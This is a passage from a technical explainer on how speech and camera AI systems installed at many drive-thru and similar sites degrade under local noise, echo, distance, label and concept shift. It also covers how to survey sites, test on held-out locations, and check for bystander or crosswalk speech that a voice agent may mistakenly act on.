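# Environmental distribution shift in audio and camera-based AI deployed across many physical locations

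## What changes when the same AI system is installed in a new place

A speech or vision system with a fixed microphone or camera takes its inputs from the place where it is installed. A restaurant chain, a city or a security firm may install the same model in hundreds of places, each of which sounds and looks somewhat different. Environmental distribution shift occurs when the sounds and images at one place, or the right answers to them, differ from those the developers used to build the model. The model can then make more mistakes there even though nobody has changed its code.

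A voice agent is a system that listens, replies in speech and takes actions such as placing an order. Suppose a restaurant chain uses one at a drive-thru speaker post, where it greets customers when a camera signals that a car is waiting. The chain installs the system at a shop on a quiet suburban lot and then, unchanged, at a shop on a busy junction. Installing a system at many locations is common. Taco Bell has voice ordering at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026). Each location, with its own microphone or camera, surroundings and layout, is a *site*, and all the sites that run the same system make up a *fleet*.

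Here is what might differ between the two shops.

| | Suburban lot | Busy junction |
|---|---|---|
| Background sound | A kitchen fan, the odd passing car | Buses, brakes, horns and sirens, rising and falling with the traffic lights |
| Other voices | Passengers in the customer's car | Passengers, people on the sidewalk, a crosswalk device that speaks its message aloud |
| Echo | Little, over open ground | A glass front and a concrete wall throw speech back at the microphone |
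| Distance | Drivers stop level with the post | A tight bend leaves many drivers a meter or two farther off |
| Light | Fairly even by day, one lamp at night | Low sun between buildings, headlights, a flashing sign |
| View | The lane against a hedge | The lane from a steeper angle, with street traffic behind it |
| Layout | Only customers drive in | Cars that have nothing to do with the shop stop within view |

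People who take orders struggle with some of this too. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) describes a worker on a headset repeating orders back over road noise.

### Distribution shift, defined

An input *x* might be a few seconds of sound or one picture, and *y* is the right answer for it, such as the words the driver spoke or the label "car waiting". P(x, y | site) is the probability of *x* and *y* occurring together at a given site. Distribution shift exists wherever this probability differs from P_train(x, y), the probability of the same pair in the training data.

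Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of test datasets, set this up in a way that suits a fleet. Every "domain" *d* (in their wildlife data, a single camera) has its own distribution P_d. The training data are a mixture of domains:

P_train = Σ q_d · P_d

where q_d is the share that domain *d* contributes. A new shop is a domain whose share was zero. That is a different problem from a change in the shares among shops already in the mixture, for instance when the junction shop starts to take half of all orders. For unseen domains Koh and colleagues typically look at the average error, and for known domains with changed shares at the error in the worst one. An installer usually faces both problems, since new sites keep opening while trade moves around among the old ones.

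### Changes in inputs, in answers and in meaning

The joint probability splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(x, y | site) = P(x | site) · P(y | x, site) = P(y | site) · P(x | y, site)

Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors while its partner stays put.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(y | x), stays the same. If a speech recognizer is installed at a road junction, its recording of "large coffee" may include the noise of a bus, but the correct transcript is still "large coffee". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a car is the same.

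An installer should distinguish between two situations that covariate shift covers. Noise from a bus may make a recording unfamiliar to the model but leave every word recoverable, so a model trained on more street noise could recognize the words correctly. Or the noise may drown out a word so completely that the recording no longer contains enough information to identify it. More training can then help the model make a plausible guess, but only a better microphone position or a repeated question will capture the word.

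In *label shift*, or *prior shift*, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, commuters at the junction order coffee, while families at the suburban lot order toffee milkshakes. When a sound is ambiguous between "coffee" and "toffee", a speech model tends toward whichever word was more common in its training data, which improves accuracy at one shop and reduces it at the other.

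A larger share of the camera detector's reports can be wrong at a site where cars are rarer, even if the camera and the look of the cars stay the same. This illustration uses the error rates from a teaching example in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026): the detector catches 68% of waiting cars and wrongly reports a car in 4% of pictures of an empty lane. At the junction, half of the pictures show a waiting car. Out of 200 pictures, the detector gives 68 correct reports and 4 false ones, so about 94% of its reports are right. At the suburban lot, only one picture in twenty shows a car. Out of 2,000 pictures, the detector gives 68 correct reports and 76 false ones, so fewer than half of its reports are right, and the agent would greet an empty lane more often than a customer.

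*Concept shift* is a change in what an input means, so that P(y | x) changes while the inputs stay the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. In much of the South, "a coke" can mean any soft drink, so the same clear recording of an order may require a follow-up question there but mean a Coca-Cola elsewhere. Concept shift can also affect cameras. At the suburban lot, an image of a car stopped next to the post means "customer waiting to order", but if the post at the junction stands beside the bays where people collect orders placed by phone, an identical image there may show someone who has already paid.

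The distinction matters because the three kinds call for different evidence. With covariate shift, unlabeled recordings from the new site already help. Developers can give each training example the weight

β(x) = P_new(x) / P_train(x)

so that examples resembling the new site count for more. The method has a hard limit: if sirens never occurred in the training data, the denominator is zero for any recording with a siren in it, and no weighting of the old data will supply one. With label shift, the missing facts are the new frequencies. *Dive into Deep Learning* shows how to estimate them from the model's own outputs and its known pattern of confusions, provided the model was reasonably accurate to begin with and the new site brings no answers of a new type. Concept shift is the awkward one, because the inputs can match the training data perfectly while the answers differ. No sound-level meter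 or image-quality check will pick that up. Somebody has to find out what the right answers are at that site.

Real sites mix all three categories of change. The junction shop has more noise, a different mix of orders, and the collection bays, so the categories are mainly useful for organizing the search for a cause.

### Differences between sites, and drift at one site

*Between-site variation* is how much true performance differs from one site to another. A site's true performance is its rate over all the orders it will handle. Scores on a test sample also depend on luck, so two equally good sites will get somewhat different scores. An average gives little information about between-site variation. If nine shops get 98% of orders right and a tenth gets 68%, the average is still 95%.

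*Drift* is change over time in the inputs or the performance at one site. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of traffic camera lenses that gradually wear and degrade the picture. Hodge and colleagues mention sensor mountings that degrade and let the sensor vibrate more. Drift at a drive-thru can also happen in a single day, when the city reroutes a bus line or the chain changes its menu. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a software library for studying such shifts in health data, analyzes change over time separately from differences between sources. Fernández-Narro and colleagues warn that both can lead to "silent failure", in which the system keeps producing answers without warning after the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

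The effects of place and season are easy to confuse. If the chain tests the suburban shop in June and the junction shop in December, the gap between the scores reflects both, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Spreading every site's tests over the same days avoids this, much as Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, interleaved days when they divided up images from wildlife cameras.

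### Why a random split of pooled data misleads

Developers normally test a model on data they kept out of its training. They usually choose those data by pooling everything and splitting it at random, so the test data come mostly from the same places as the training data. If the system will be installed in new places, this test doesn't measure how well it will work there.

Suppose the chain has 1,000 recordings from each of ten shops and randomly assigns 80% of all the recordings to training and 20% to testing. Every shop then has roughly 800 recordings for training and 200 for testing. Each test recording has the same fan, echo and microphone as hundreds of training recordings. The score therefore estimates how well the model will do on further recordings from these ten shops, not how well it will do in an eleventh.

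The overlap can be even closer with audio. *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026), a study of detecting drones by sound, describes a public dataset of short clips cut from long recordings. Clips from one recording share a background, a recording channel and even the individual drone, so a random split places near-duplicates on both sides. To avoid the same problem with ships, *UniqueShip* (2026) requires all recordings of a given ship to stay on the same side of the split.

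Repeating the random split does not help. As Baygin and colleagues point out, the repeated scores may be close to one another, but they still measure performance in familiar surroundings. Developers have to hold out the kind of unit that will be new in use, which here means whole sites.

A *held-out site* is one whose data played no part in building the model. A site doesn't qualify if the team trained on its recordings or used them to set the volume normalization, tune the threshold above which the camera reports a car, or choose between two candidate models. Once a team changes the system in response to a result from a held-out site, that site becomes development data and the team needs a new one.

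The random split is fair in one case, which doesn't apply to most installers. A chain with ten shops and no plans for an eleventh needs to know how well the system works across those ten in their present mix, and a random split of their data measures that, leaving aside drift and the near-duplicate clips.

### Shortcut learning

Familiar surroundings help so much partly because of *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on something that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder, more realistic conditions. Its standard example is a classifier that uses grass as evidence for "cow" and so fails on a cow at the beach. At the drive-thru, the rumble of an idling engine might have come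 before nearly every order in the training data. A model could then treat rumble as the sign that a customer is present, which would work at the suburban lot until an electric car pulled in, and would work badly at the junction, where engines rumble all day. A random split cannot expose the shortcut, because rumble and customers also occur together in the test data. Exposing it requires data in which the background does not predict the answer. For audio, a more direct check is to cut out the speech and give the classifier only what is left, as *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes for speech recordings from clinical datasets. If the classifier can still predict the answer, the recordings contain information about it outside the speech.

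### Measures of what goes wrong

*Word error rate* (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a driver says "two cheeseburgers no onions and a large coffee" and the transcript reads "two cheeseburgers onions and a large toffee please". One word is wrong ("toffee"), one is missing ("no") and one is added ("please"). The driver spoke eight words, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. WER counts all three errors equally, though "please" is harmless and the missing "no" means the driver gets unwanted onions. A voice agent therefore also needs a measure of whether the order was correct.

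*Signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is how much stronger the wanted speech is than all other sound at the microphone. In decibels, using the formula that Shulman gives,

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, the driver's voice is as powerful as all other sound combined. At 10 dB it is ten times as powerful, at 20 dB a hundred times, and below 0 dB it is weaker. "Noise" here includes the passenger talking and the crosswalk device, so two sites can have the same SNR even if one has a steady fan in the background and the other has intelligible speech.

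A *handover* occurs when a person takes over a task that the AI system began. Restaurants count orders that need crew intervention, the measure used in PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). Handovers are easy to count at every site, which makes them convenient for monitoring a fleet. But a low rate may mean either that the agent is getting orders right or that it is completing wrong orders that nobody notices until the customer opens the bag.

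### The order of the work

The installer first measures the surroundings at each candidate site, including sound, distance, echo, light, view, layout, and the voices and signals nearby. These measurements show how the sites differ, so the installer can choose which ones to test and how many samples to take at each. The installer then tests the system on the installed equipment, against pass marks set beforehand. If a site fails, the repair has to fit the cause. Moving a microphone, for example, won't fix an error caused by a car that stopped to collect a phone order. After the repair, the installer tests the site again and keeps rechecking it for as long as the system runs there.

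## Measuring noise, distance and echo at a site, and their effect on speech recognition

A driver's spoken order changes several times before it is transcribed. The voice weakens on its way to the speaker post. Engines, fans and other people add noise, and walls reflect delayed copies of all these sounds. The microphone adds a faint hiss and clips any sound too loud for it. Software then often removes the stretches it classifies as silence before the recognizer turns the rest into words. Any of these steps can cause a word to be lost, and most of them vary by site.

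### From the mouth to the microphone

In the open, a voice loses about 6 dB every time the distance doubles, because the same energy spreads over four times the area. If L₁ is the level one meter from the mouth, the level at r meters is

L(r) = L₁ − 20 · log₁₀(r)

A voice that measures 60 dB at one meter measures about 54 dB at two meters and 48 dB at four. The loss is smaller near walls because reflected sound adds to the level, but the reflections arrive late and blur the words.

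Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, a benchmark for recognizing speech from across a room, write everything that reaches the recognizer as one sum:

y(t) = (h_s * s)(t) + Σ_k (h_k * n_k)(t) + d(t)

The recorded signal at time t is y(t), and s(t) is the driver's voice as it would sound with no surroundings. The term h_s is the *room impulse response* from the driver to the microphone, which is the click and reflections the microphone would pick up if someone made one very short click at the driver's mouth. The asterisk stands for convolution, in which each instant of the voice produces its own copy of this response and the copies add up. If the only reflection comes off a glass front and arrives 30 milliseconds after the direct sound at half its strength, the microphone receives s(t) + 0.5 · s(t − 0.03). Each noise source n_k, such as a bus or a kitchen fan, has its own response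 h_k, and d(t) is the noise of the device itself.

The SNR at the microphone follows from the same terms. Write y_s for the voice after its trip through the surroundings (h_s * s) and y_n for all the outside noise after its own trips. Then

SNR = 10 · log₁₀ [ Σ y_s²(t) / Σ (y_n(t) + d(t))² ]

Both sums include only the moments when the driver is speaking, because pauses would add noise but no speech. Since y_s includes echoes of the driver's voice, the formula counts echo as speech. Speech at a site with a high SNR can therefore still be hard to transcribe, so an installer needs to measure echo separately.

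The driver's voice, arriving at 54 dB from two meters away, has an SNR of 14 dB against a 40 dB background and 4 dB against a 50 dB background. Saini and colleagues sort their recordings into three SNR bands: high (14 dB or more), middle (8 to 12 dB) and low (−2 to 6 dB). Speech in the quieter lane is therefore at the bottom of the high band, and 10 dB more traffic noise moves it past the middle band into the low one.

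The 14 dB is slightly too high because it leaves out device noise, d(t), which Saini and colleagues assume is 35 to 40 dB. Noise sources combine by adding their powers, not their decibel values, so a 40 dB background plus 40 dB of device noise makes 43 dB. Including device noise lowers the 14 dB to between 11 and 13 dB but barely changes the 4 dB at the louder lane, so a poor microphone is mostly a problem at quiet sites.

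People also raise their voices in noise without meaning to, so the true SNR at a loud site is probably better than calculated here. But a raised voice differs in pitch, pace and syllable length, which can cause additional recognition errors. The FFASR recordings don't capture this because all the speech plays at one level.

### What FFASR measured

Saini and colleagues used 889 quality-checked recordings of fifteen people reading English sentences in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb reflections. They combined these with computed impulse responses for 14 furnished rooms, including offices, classrooms and restaurants, and added one or two noise sources. They measured the SNR of the finished mixture at the microphone. An SNR set at the source is a poor predictor of this value because reflected energy builds up differently in every room. All nine test conditions use the same talkers,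 so differences between voices can't explain the differences in score.

The table gives WER for the 15 leading systems out of the 24 that Saini and colleagues tested.

| Condition | Mean WER | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the microphone, no echo or noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| High SNR | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle SNR | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Low SNR | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |
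| High SNR, moving talker | 11.5% | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Middle SNR, moving talker | 23.2% | 15.3% | 32.3% |
| Low SNR, moving talker | 43.5% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| One office, measured echo | 29.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| The same office, simulated echo | 27.7% | 18.6% | 42.6% |

The best and worst systems are less than two points apart near the microphone but almost 29 points apart at low SNR. A chain that picks its recognizer from scores on clean speech is therefore choosing almost at random for its noisy sites. The best system at low SNR (28.4%) does about as well as the worst at middle SNR (29.5%), so enough noise at a site can cancel the whole advantage of a better model.

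Recognition is only slightly worse when the talker is moving, by 1.3 points at high SNR, 2.7 at middle SNR and 2.2 at low SNR. Saini and colleagues had expected the effect to keep growing as the noise rose. They suggest that at low SNR the noise already causes most of the errors and hides the effect of movement. Their moving and still recordings are matched only by SNR band, so these differences are approximate. For a driver who rolls forward while ordering, the change in distance probably matters more than the motion.

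Some systems add words that nobody said, which is worse than mishearing. At low SNR, the two smallest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognizer, had WERs of 117% and 137%, though both score below 10% on clean speech. WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. During stretches of noise with little or no speech, these models produced repeated phrases or whole invented sentences. A voice agent that acts on its transcript could add an invented item to a customer's bill.

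The two office conditions test whether simulation can replace measurement. Saini and colleagues measured 44 impulse responses in one real office, first with bare brick walls, then furnished, then with sound-absorbing panels, and simulated the same 44. For a given system, the two scores differed by 1.7 points on average. They describe the gap as roughly zero on average, but their own 95% interval for it runs from 0.7 to 1.9 points, so the measured echo was probably a little harder for the systems. For some weaker systems the gap reached 12.7 points. Seven of the eight people behind FFASR work for Treble Technologies, which sells acoustic simulation, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *Treble Technologies and Hugging Face Benchmark ASR Models*. The result looks sound for good recognizers in a room like that office, but it doesn't justify skipping measurements at a drive-thru lane.

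FFASR has other limits for an installer. All its rooms are indoors. It uses a single microphone channel, so it can't show how much an array of microphones would help. The speech is read aloud, without the hesitations of someone studying a menu. It leaves out closed commercial systems because scoring them would mean sending the secret test recordings to other companies. An installer that uses an open model can submit that model to Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard* and get its scores.

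### Commercial systems in a real room

Some evidence on closed systems comes from recordings that predate FFASR. *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018) describes speech played through a loudspeaker in real rooms and recorded with distant microphones. The recognizer tested had a word error rate of 9.3% on the original audio and 19.0% on the distant recordings without added noise. Errors rose with distance and varied by room.

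Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, ran 100 of those sentences, all from one room, through eleven current systems, nine of them commercial services. WER was 2.1% to 4.3% on the clean originals and 4.2% to 10.5% with a distant microphone in a quiet room. It was 10.3% to 50.4% with a television playing, and 38.7% to 94.9% with several people talking in the background.

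Rankings changed between conditions here too. Zoom's service was worse than average with a distant microphone in the quiet room, but it had the fewest errors with the television or the talkers. Most errors with background talkers were missing words. Deepgram's service left out 93.5% of the words, and Google's Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds on 67 of the 100 recordings. An agent that gets no text can ask the driver to repeat the order, so missing text is often easier to handle than the sentences that the small Whisper models invent. Missing text is dangerous when only part of an order is lost, because the transcript has no visible gap.

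The speech detector that runs before many recognizers can also drop words. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind a detector that removes apparent silence, its WER on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. With another model, Qwen3-ASR, relaxing the detector's settings cut the share of missing whispered words from 32.2% to 5.7% without raising the WER on ordinary speech. These figures come from 16 messages by one person, and whispering differs from speaking softly from far away. An installer who finds whole phrases missing at a site should still check the detector before suspecting the model or the noise.

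### Two noises at the same level can do very different damage

A sound-level meter can give the same reading for an idling engine and a crowd, but a recognizer copes far better with the engine. *Oído* (2026), which presents a recognizer small enough for a five-dollar chip, includes a test of six small models on 300 sentences with different noises at the same SNR. For the smallest English version of Whisper, WER was 5.6% with no noise. At an SNR of 5 dB it was:

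- 5.9% with car noise
- 7.5% with kitchen noise
- 12.3% with cafeteria noise, which includes people talking
- 35.9% with four people talking at once

The order of difficulty was the same for all six models. Car noise lies mostly at low frequencies, well away from the consonants that distinguish words, while other people's speech covers the same range as the driver's. A larger model would have lower error rates, but the order probably wouldn't change much, since the large commercial systems also did far worse with background talkers than with a television.

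So the SNR bands are only a rough guide to a particular site. A drive-thru lane at 4 dB with a steady diesel engine may be usable even when one at 10 dB next to a busy bus stop is not. In the same test, four talkers at 10 dB caused more errors (14.5%) than cafeteria noise at 5 dB.

### Echo

Echo makes each sound overlap the fading end of the one before it, so a loud vowel can cover the soft consonant that follows. *Reverberation time* is how long sound takes to fade by 60 dB after its source stops. The *direct-to-reverberant ratio* compares, in decibels, the energy that travels straight from the mouth to the microphone with the energy that arrives by reflection. Reverberation time depends mostly on the place, but the ratio also depends on where the driver stops, because the direct voice weakens with distance while the reflections stay about as strong.

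In *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami (2026) combined audiobook sentences with simulated impulse responses and ran Whisper's "small" version on 1,500 of them, with and without echo. Echo raised the word error rate (WER) from 5.20% to 7.70%. With echo, WER was about 6% at reverberation times of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. Echo did almost no harm where the direct voice was more than 10 dB stronger than the reflections. Most recordings with more than half the words wrong had both a reverberation time above 0.8 seconds and a direct voice weaker than the reflections.

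A companion test, *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026), compares five sizes of Whisper on 1,600 sentences. Echo raised the reported WER by 15.50 points for the smallest model, by 11.44, 7.44 and 5.94 points for the next three sizes, and by 2.31 points for the largest. The ordering is believable, but the numbers are probably not word error rates. The models scored 29% to 55% on clean speech while getting only 2% to 4% of the letters wrong, and Whisper "small" scored 35.88% here against 5.20% in Goswami's other test.

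A likely explanation is that the scoring software treated each sentence as one long word, so a single error made the whole sentence wrong. All ten scores, clean and with echo, correspond to a whole number of sentences out of 1,600; 54.88%, for instance, is 878 sentences. If this explanation is right, echo made the smallest model get 248 more sentences wrong and the largest 37 more. A sentence-level score is arguably closer to the measure of correct orders that a restaurant needs. Goswami also calls these impulse responses real, but they come from a collection that the *RIR-Mega-Speech* paper describes as simulated.

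Echo and noise together may be worse than either alone, though the evidence is mixed. When Goswami added white noise at an SNR of 10 to 15 dB to speech that already had echo, the WER of Whisper "small" rose from 8.00% to 30.95%. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), similar noise at 10 dB had little effect on overall WER when there was no added echo, while strong echo without the noise raised WER for some models. Either the echo or the choice of models could explain why noise had a larger effect in Goswami's test. An installer can test with the site's echo and noise together instead of guessing.

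### Average scores and the worst orders

In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test called WildASR from recordings of real people speaking English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They degraded the recordings in one way at a time, for example by adding echo or simulating a more distant microphone, and tested seven speech recognition systems on them.

Tay and colleagues plotted the errors of one system, Qwen2-Audio, in English and Chinese against reverberation time. The overall error rate rose gradually, but the 90th percentile, the error rate that only the worst tenth of utterances exceed, rose faster. At a moderately echoey site, the average can therefore look acceptable while a minority of customers get nonsense. They suggest treating the point where the 90th percentile starts to climb steeply as the limit for use. That seems sensible, but they show the curve for only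 one model, so each installer would have to plot it for its own system.

The average across systems can mislead as well. With a distant microphone, the mean WER of seven systems on read English rose from 4.1% to 15.8%. Almost four-fifths of that rise came from one system, Deepgram's Nova 2, which reached 71.0%. The other six stayed between 5.1% and 8.9%. Several of the systems now have newer versions, so the individual scores are dated, but a buyer should still ask for results on the exact model rather than an average across systems.

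Results from one language or style of speech also predict results from others poorly. Tay and colleagues inserted bursts of steady noise, 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between fragments of speech. Something like this happens whenever a driver pauses over the menu with the engine running. The bursts raised the word error rate by 2.5 points on read English and 67.7 points on conversational English. On conversational Chinese, the character error rate rose by 10.3 points, and on Japanese it rose by 118.9 because some systems filled the gaps with invented text. A chain that tests its agent with staff reading from a script could miss this problem.

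Human listeners had an average error rate of only 4.7% on samples from WildASR, so most of the words were still intelligible and a better recognizer could have transcribed them. This may not hold at very low SNR.

### The sound survey

A surveyor's job is to find out what the microphone will receive when customers are actually there. The main things to record are these.

| What to record | How | Why |
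|---|---|---|
| Background level | Log it for every opening hour, on weekdays and weekends, at the microphone's position | Gives the SNR for each hour |
| Peaks | Count trucks, horns and sirens, with their level and length | A loud moment can wipe out a word |
| Kind of sound | Save short recordings through the microphone that will stay there | Voices do more harm than engines at the same level |
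| Talker distance | Mark where drivers' mouths are, including the farthest tenth and high vehicles | Doubling the distance costs about 6 dB |
| Echo | Record the impulse response from the driver's position | Gives the reverberation time and shows which wall is responsible |
| Wind | Measure speed at the post, across seasons if possible | Wind makes noise in the microphone itself |
| Device | Record with the lane quiet, then with a loud voice close by | Reveals hiss, and a volume setting that is too high |

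The most obvious mistake is to measure only at a quiet hour. Suppose the surveyor measures 40 dB of noise at three in the afternoon, but the level is 50 dB at lunch, when most orders come in. With the driver at two meters, the surveyor would report an SNR of 14 dB, while most orders would be taken at 4 dB. In FFASR, mean WER was 10.1% in the SNR band that includes 14 dB and 41.3% in the band that includes 4 dB. Those figures come from indoor rooms and won't carry over exactly to a lane, but a gap that large could easily decide whether the site is usable. Weighting each hour's measurements by its number of orders describes the site much better than averaging over the day.

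Noise peaks need separate treatment because they affect a larger share of orders than the share of time they occupy. If trucks brake at the traffic lights for 10 seconds every two minutes, the noise is present only about 8% of the time. But a 40-second order overlaps the noise if it starts during the braking or in the 40 seconds before. That is 50 seconds out of every 120, so about 42% of orders include truck noise. Its effect on recognition depends on which words it covers, which is a reason to test with complete orders.

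Surveyors can also make arithmetic errors. Averaging decibel readings directly understates loud periods. For example, half an hour at 40 dB and half an hour at 60 dB have an average power of 57 dB, not 50. A recording of someone speaking at the site also contains the noise, so comparing it with the noise alone overstates the SNR. With speech at 54 dB and noise at 50 dB, the combined level is about 55.5 dB, so the SNR appears to be 5.5 dB instead of 4. The surveyor should convert both levels to power and subtract the noise before calculating the SNR. Automatic volume control or noise suppression in the device can also distort the levels, so the surveyor should take these readings with both switched off, then make a second recording with the normal settings.

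To measure echo, the surveyor can play a test sound from a loudspeaker at the driver's head height and compute the impulse response from the recording. Goswami describes the standard way to get a reverberation time from the impulse response. The software squares the response, adds up the energy backward from the end, and converts the result to decibels. It then fits a straight line between −5 and −35 dB and extends it to −60 dB.

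This works well in rooms, but an outdoor lane may have only one or two strong reflections and no smooth decay, so the surveyor should keep the whole response and look at the delays. Sound travels about 34 meters in a tenth of a second, so a wall five meters behind the car returns the voice after roughly 30 milliseconds, and a building 15 meters away after almost 90. *Clarity*, a common measure in room acoustics, uses a cutoff of 50 milliseconds. Reflections that arrive earlier tend to support speech, and later ones tend to blur it. The distant building may therefore do more harm than the near wall if its echo is strong enough.

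A site survey can miss wind noise because a sound-level meter normally has a foam cover that keeps wind out. Rhodes (2017), in *Real-Time Wind Noise Detection and Suppression with Neural-Based Signal Reconstruction*, tested speech recognition on a pair of smart glasses in front of a wind machine. Wind below 8 miles per hour made almost no difference, errors were moderate from 9 to 15, and they rose sharply above that. The test used about a minute of speech and one device with a thin foam cover, so the thresholds for a speaker post could be different. A surveyor can find those thresholds by recording through the installed microphone on a windy day.

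## Checking for bystanders, announcements and crosswalk messages that a voice agent may obey

In the noise tests, other people's voices interfered more than engines because they covered the words of the person speaking. Even when nearby speech doesn't cover the customer's words, a recognizer may transcribe a passer-by perfectly, and the voice agent may then act on words the customer never spoke.

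Word error rate (WER) may not reveal that a voice agent is obeying bystanders. If the reference transcript includes everyone within range of the microphone, a system that transcribes both the driver and a passer-by perfectly has a WER of zero. A better recognizer may make the problem worse, because it can pick up voices that a weaker one would lose in traffic noise.

### Failures of content, speaker and timing

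In a *content* failure, the system gets the words wrong. The driver says "fifteen nuggets," and the agent answers, "Fifty nuggets. Anything else?"

In a *speaker* failure, the agent hears the words correctly but takes them from the wrong person. The driver says "a large coffee" while a woman in the next lane tells her own speaker post, "and two milkshakes." The agent answers the driver, "One large coffee and two milkshakes." Recognizing voices would only partly solve this. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) point out in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, a survey of 136 works, that identifying a speaker doesn't establish that the speaker may give a command. The woman in the next lane can't add to the driver's order, but a passenger in the driver's car probably can, so an agent that accepted only the first voice would reject some valid requests.

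In a *timing* failure, the agent speaks, stops or acts at the wrong moment. For example, a driver says "a large coffee and," then pauses to read the menu, and the agent answers, "One large coffee. Please pull forward." The agent can also stop too early. If the driver tells a child "hold on" while the agent is reading back the order, the agent may break off halfway and leave the driver waiting for the price.

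### The sounds of a crosswalk signal

An accessible pedestrian signal is a crosswalk device that communicates through sound and touch, sometimes with spoken words. KQED reports that hundreds of intersections in San Francisco and thousands more across the country have these signals. They make a good worked example because official rules specify what they play. The table is based on Caltrans' *Accessible Pedestrian Signals and Detectors* (2026), California's version of the federal manual.

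| Sound | When it plays | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Locator tone | Every second while the walk sound is off | At most 0.15 seconds long |
| "Wait" | At each press of the button, on devices with a pilot light | One spoken word |
| Information message | After a longer press, while the walk sign is off | "Wait to cross Broadway at Grand" |
| Walk tone | During the walk signal | 8 to 10 ticks a second, strongest at 880 Hz |
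| Walk message | During the walk signal, instead of the tone, where two devices on a corner are less than 10 feet apart | "Broadway. Walk sign is on to cross Broadway" |

The locator tone is a beep or tick, and "Wait" confirms that the device has registered a button press, according to the City of Chicago's *Accessible Pedestrian Signals (APS) Pilot Project* (2019). Many corners never play a full sentence, so a surveyor has to press the buttons in person.

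Caltrans advises setting the tones and walk messages at most 5 dBA louder than the surroundings (dBA is a decibel scale adjusted for human hearing). It also requires the device to adjust its volume to the traffic, up to 100 dBA. If a message is 5 dB above the traffic at one meter, it is 7 dB below the traffic at four meters, after two doublings of distance. This difference is the same on quiet and loud streets because the device adjusts its volume.

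The driver's voice doesn't rise with traffic noise in the same way. With 50 dB of traffic, the message reaches a microphone four meters away at 43 dB, well below the 54 dB of a driver at two meters. With 60 dB of traffic, it arrives at 53 dB, almost as loud as the driver. The message therefore becomes louder relative to the driver when traffic noise is already making recognition difficult. Noise suppression could make matters worse if it removes the traffic noise and keeps the speech.

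These are estimates for open ground, and people's experience varies. In WHYY's *Voice-automated pedestrian signals get mixed reviews*, the owner of a lunch truck near a Philadelphia crossing could hear the signal's voice from the truck but sometimes found it hard to understand.

### How a spoken "Wait" could affect an order

This hazard is inferred from the specifications and from how voice agents handle speech, and no incident is known. An installer should test for it without assuming that it explains failures at a site.

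The agent could take "Wait" as an instruction. Suppose a pedestrian presses the crosswalk button just after the driver asks for a large coffee. The transcript reads "a large coffee wait," and the agent puts the order on hold as if the driver had asked it to. A filter that discards irrelevant sentences might catch "Walk sign is on to cross Broadway," but it would probably let "wait" through, because drivers say that too.

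The same word, "Wait", could also interrupt the agent. Many agents stop talking when they detect speech so that customers can break in. If the agent detects "Wait" while reading back an order, the driver may hear "That's one large coffee and" followed by silence.

How an overheard "Wait" affects the agent's reply depends on how the agent detects the end of a turn. *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, by Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues, describes the common rule of replying after a fixed silence, such as half a second or one second. Under that rule, "Wait" restarts the count and delays the reply. An agent that judges from the words whether a sentence is complete could instead reply too early. "A large coffee and" is plainly unfinished, but "A large coffee and wait" may look like a complete request, so the agent answers while the driver is still reading the menu.

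A locator tone that lasts 0.15 seconds and repeats every second leaves gaps of 0.85 seconds. If the speech detector mistook the tone for a voice, an agent that needs a full second of silence would never reply. A good detector should reject the tone, but this is easy to check.

Asking the city to turn off the voice is not an acceptable remedy. LFLegal (2025) describes the announcement as critical safety information for people who can't see the visual signal, and Caltrans doesn't allow cities to restrict these signals to certain hours. An installer also can't assume that a crosswalk will play only the official wording. Martin reports in *Pedestrians hear AI-generated messages from billionaires at hacked crosswalks* that tampered crosswalks in Seattle and Silicon Valley played imitations of tech billionaires in 2025.

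### Tests with side remarks and interruptions

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial agents that can listen and speak at the same time. A simulated customer phoned each agent to complete 278 tasks, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. To pass a task, the agent had to leave the company's database in the correct state.

The clean condition had American accents and no background noise or interruptions. The realistic condition added:

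- other accents, brief gaps in the connection and occasional muffling
- street or indoor noise about 15 dB below the voice
- roughly one burst a minute, such as a car horn, siren or barking dog
- interruptions by the customer, and an occasional "mm-hmm"
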